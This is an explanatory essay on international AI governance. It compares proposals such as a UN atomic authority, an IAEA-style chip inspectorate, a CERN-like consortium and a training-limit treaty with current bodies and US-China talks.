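The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspections alone could not work. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

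Bernard Baruch kept the outline but wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters, punish violators swiftly and leave mining to private industry. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have let the United States learn where the Soviet Union's uranium was and then abandon the process while keeping all its bombs. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States first destroy its bombs, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that each country punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

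Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would probably have defeated the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power, and no order of steps would have left both sides secure. Policymaking was also badly confused. One American war plan assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Still, better information and clearer thinking would probably not have produced an agreement.

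The episode shows that a government can seriously offer to give up a monopoly on a decisive weapon, at least on its own terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this was a single case, and one large shock might have changed the result. They cite a historian's suggestion that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

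The Acheson–Lilienthal plan might not have worked even if Baruch had left it alone. It relied partly on "denaturing" uranium so that it could fuel reactors but not bombs, which turned out to be impossible. An AI treaty that depends on monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet carries the same kind of risk.

### A climate panel for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for shared scientific advice. Its scientists assess published research, and governments then approve a summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later.

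The United Nations has created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts from every region. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, and Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports that their first full assessment is due in 2027.

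AI may change too quickly for this model. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's press release, in which the experts warn that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Agreement on the science also doesn't ensure action, since global emissions have risen a good deal since the IPCC's first report in 1990. The panel has no compliance to check because it imposes no duties, but it can't order a company to show it an unreleased model, so it may learn about new dangers only after the company does.

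### Inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with much less power than the authority proposed in 1946. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with visits, seals and cameras. The agency can't punish anyone, but it can report violations to the Security Council. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency for superintelligence in May 2023, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea of an AI watchdog the following month.

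The legal scholar Simon Chesterman questions the analogy between AI and nuclear energy in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). He points out that nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials found in only some places. AI has no single ingredient like uranium, though advanced chips come closest.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear powers, and they admit inspectors only to sites they choose. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect nearly all other countries, but the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, would choose which of their sites to open.

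Inspectors could at least count chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A data centre of that size uses as much electricity as a town, so satellites and power records could probably reveal it. A run a hundred times smaller would need about 290 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building. A high limit on training is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one.

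Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. A developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it and check the results against the snapshots. If this worked, inspectors could confirm the size of a run while learning little else, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security. Nobody has tested the method between hostile states, and companies have already sold millions of chips without this feature.

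### A joint laboratory

European governments founded CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share the cost of experiments that none could easily afford alone. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such development everywhere else. The consortium would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority than to CERN, because CERN has no monopoly on physics research.

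CERN's members give up little military advantage by sharing its results, whereas members of an AI consortium would be sharing a source of power. The 1946 idea of balancing nuclear facilities between countries would also work less well for AI. If the consortium broke up, every member could keep a copy of its best model, but the United States would have far more chips to run it on.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which Dafoe co-wrote, includes a milder option in which countries pool only their safety research. Unlike members of a monopoly, they would not have to prove that nobody was training a rival model in secret. But the project might take safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and those companies might refuse to share their latest models with it.

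### A treaty to limit training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations used in training, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research until people could build superintelligence safely. The proposal would introduce these measures in stages, and the paper discusses how to find chips that companies have already sold.

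History gives little reason to expect great powers to agree to restrict advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology unless they had a ready substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons seems to fit this pattern, because the superpowers still had nuclear weapons. Even so, the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The treaty's lack of inspections made this easier. According to the article, rules against the spread of dangerous AI, together with norms on its use, are a more realistic foundation for governance. Such rules would probably leave the leading countries free to keep racing.

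A limit on training also weakens as methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100 times the permitted number of operations, and researchers cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. A developer could then build the model within the limit in just over four years. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. But inspectors can't detect a better algorithm by counting chips, so they would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers.

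### What governments have built

No international body can yet inspect a developer or stop a training run. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes. Its members, which do not include China, share methods for testing models and run joint tests.

The United Nations scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society among the participants. The dialogue lets countries without major AI companies present their views, but it can't make binding rules.

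The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a limit on training, have their own talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's September description of their new dialogue and incident channel. The descriptions are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on to each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into a website in either country might qualify. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the limited results in September might already be close to the most that relations between the two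 countries would allow.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent had expected the two sides to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether a formal session took place there.

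The agreement was narrow. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China opposed the restriction, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

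A promise to keep humans involved is very hard to verify. An officer who approves a target in two seconds is technically involved, and a rival would need access to secret software to know whether the approval made any difference. Dafoe also quotes Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, who wrote that even Pentagon supporters of human control conceded it was impossible when a response had to be instant. The incident channel requires less of both sides, because a government can report an accident without admitting inspectors. The channel is therefore more likely to last, by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning.

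### Whose decision it is

Dafoe defines AI governance in terms of how "humanity" can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, but most governments have had little part in the decisions. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body counted the members of seven prominent initiatives outside the United Nations, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none.

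The count somewhat exaggerates how excluded countries are. Some of the seven initiatives came from clubs such as the G7, which most countries can't join. The count also omits the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 UNESCO members adopted. But signing a declaration doesn't give a country much control over AI. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that many developing countries depend on AI they can't build, inspect or audit.

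An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It would be the quickest way to limit training, but two governments would be deciding how much risk everyone else must accept. The UN General Assembly includes nearly every country, but it can't bind its members, and it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India. Neither arrangement amounts to a decision by humanity. If the two governments negotiate limits, other countries could reasonably demand to see the inspectors' findings, hear about accidents and share in the benefits.

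### The danger of a world authority

Dafoe suggests at the end of his 2022 chapter that increasingly powerful technology and competition between great powers may be incompatible with humanity's long-run flourishing, which is an argument for a strong global authority. He also warns, citing the economist Bryan Caplan, that such an authority could bring excessive centralisation and even global totalitarianism. Caplan argues that contact with freer and richer countries has helped to undermine totalitarian governments. Under a single world government, there would be no other country to compare it with or escape to.

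The choice between rivalry among states and an authority that would end it depends on risks that nobody can measure. Suppose the rivalry carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophic war each year, or about 39% over a century. An authority with a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny might look safer. If the yearly risk of war were only 0.1%, or about 10% over a century, the authority would look more dangerous. A tyranny might also last much longer than a century.

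How dangerous an authority would be depends largely on its powers. A consortium with the only superintelligent system might be able to rule the world, whereas an agency that only counted chips would be unlikely to. But an agency too weak to oppress anyone could not stop a great power from cheating. States could divide the powers, for example by letting one body inspect while national governments kept the right to impose sanctions. That would make oppression less likely, but enforcement would again depend on rival governments.

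### One central body or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp ask in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) whether one international organisation should handle AI. A central body could have more political influence and spare small countries the expense of sending diplomats to a dozen forums. It could also stop governments from *forum shopping*, taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to favour them.

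But a central body may be slow and brittle. The World Trade Organization had a single court of appeal for trade disputes, and the United States disabled it in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges. A central body must also choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept. Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed organisation could be worth having, but locking in a bad one could be worse than having several organisations.

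Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies, partly because governments disagree about what regulation is for. The United States has favoured markets, the EU has emphasised rights, and China has insisted on state control. Separate bodies let rivals cooperate on accidents while they disagree about censorship. They can also leave gaps, since an inspection agency, a safety network and a bilateral dialogue might each assume that another body was handling a dangerous training run.

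Cihon and colleagues expected AI governance to remain fragmented and advised watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. So far the signs are poor. The UN panel found that the more than 40 existing governance frameworks and ethical guidelines were inconsistent and that people had rarely tested whether they worked.
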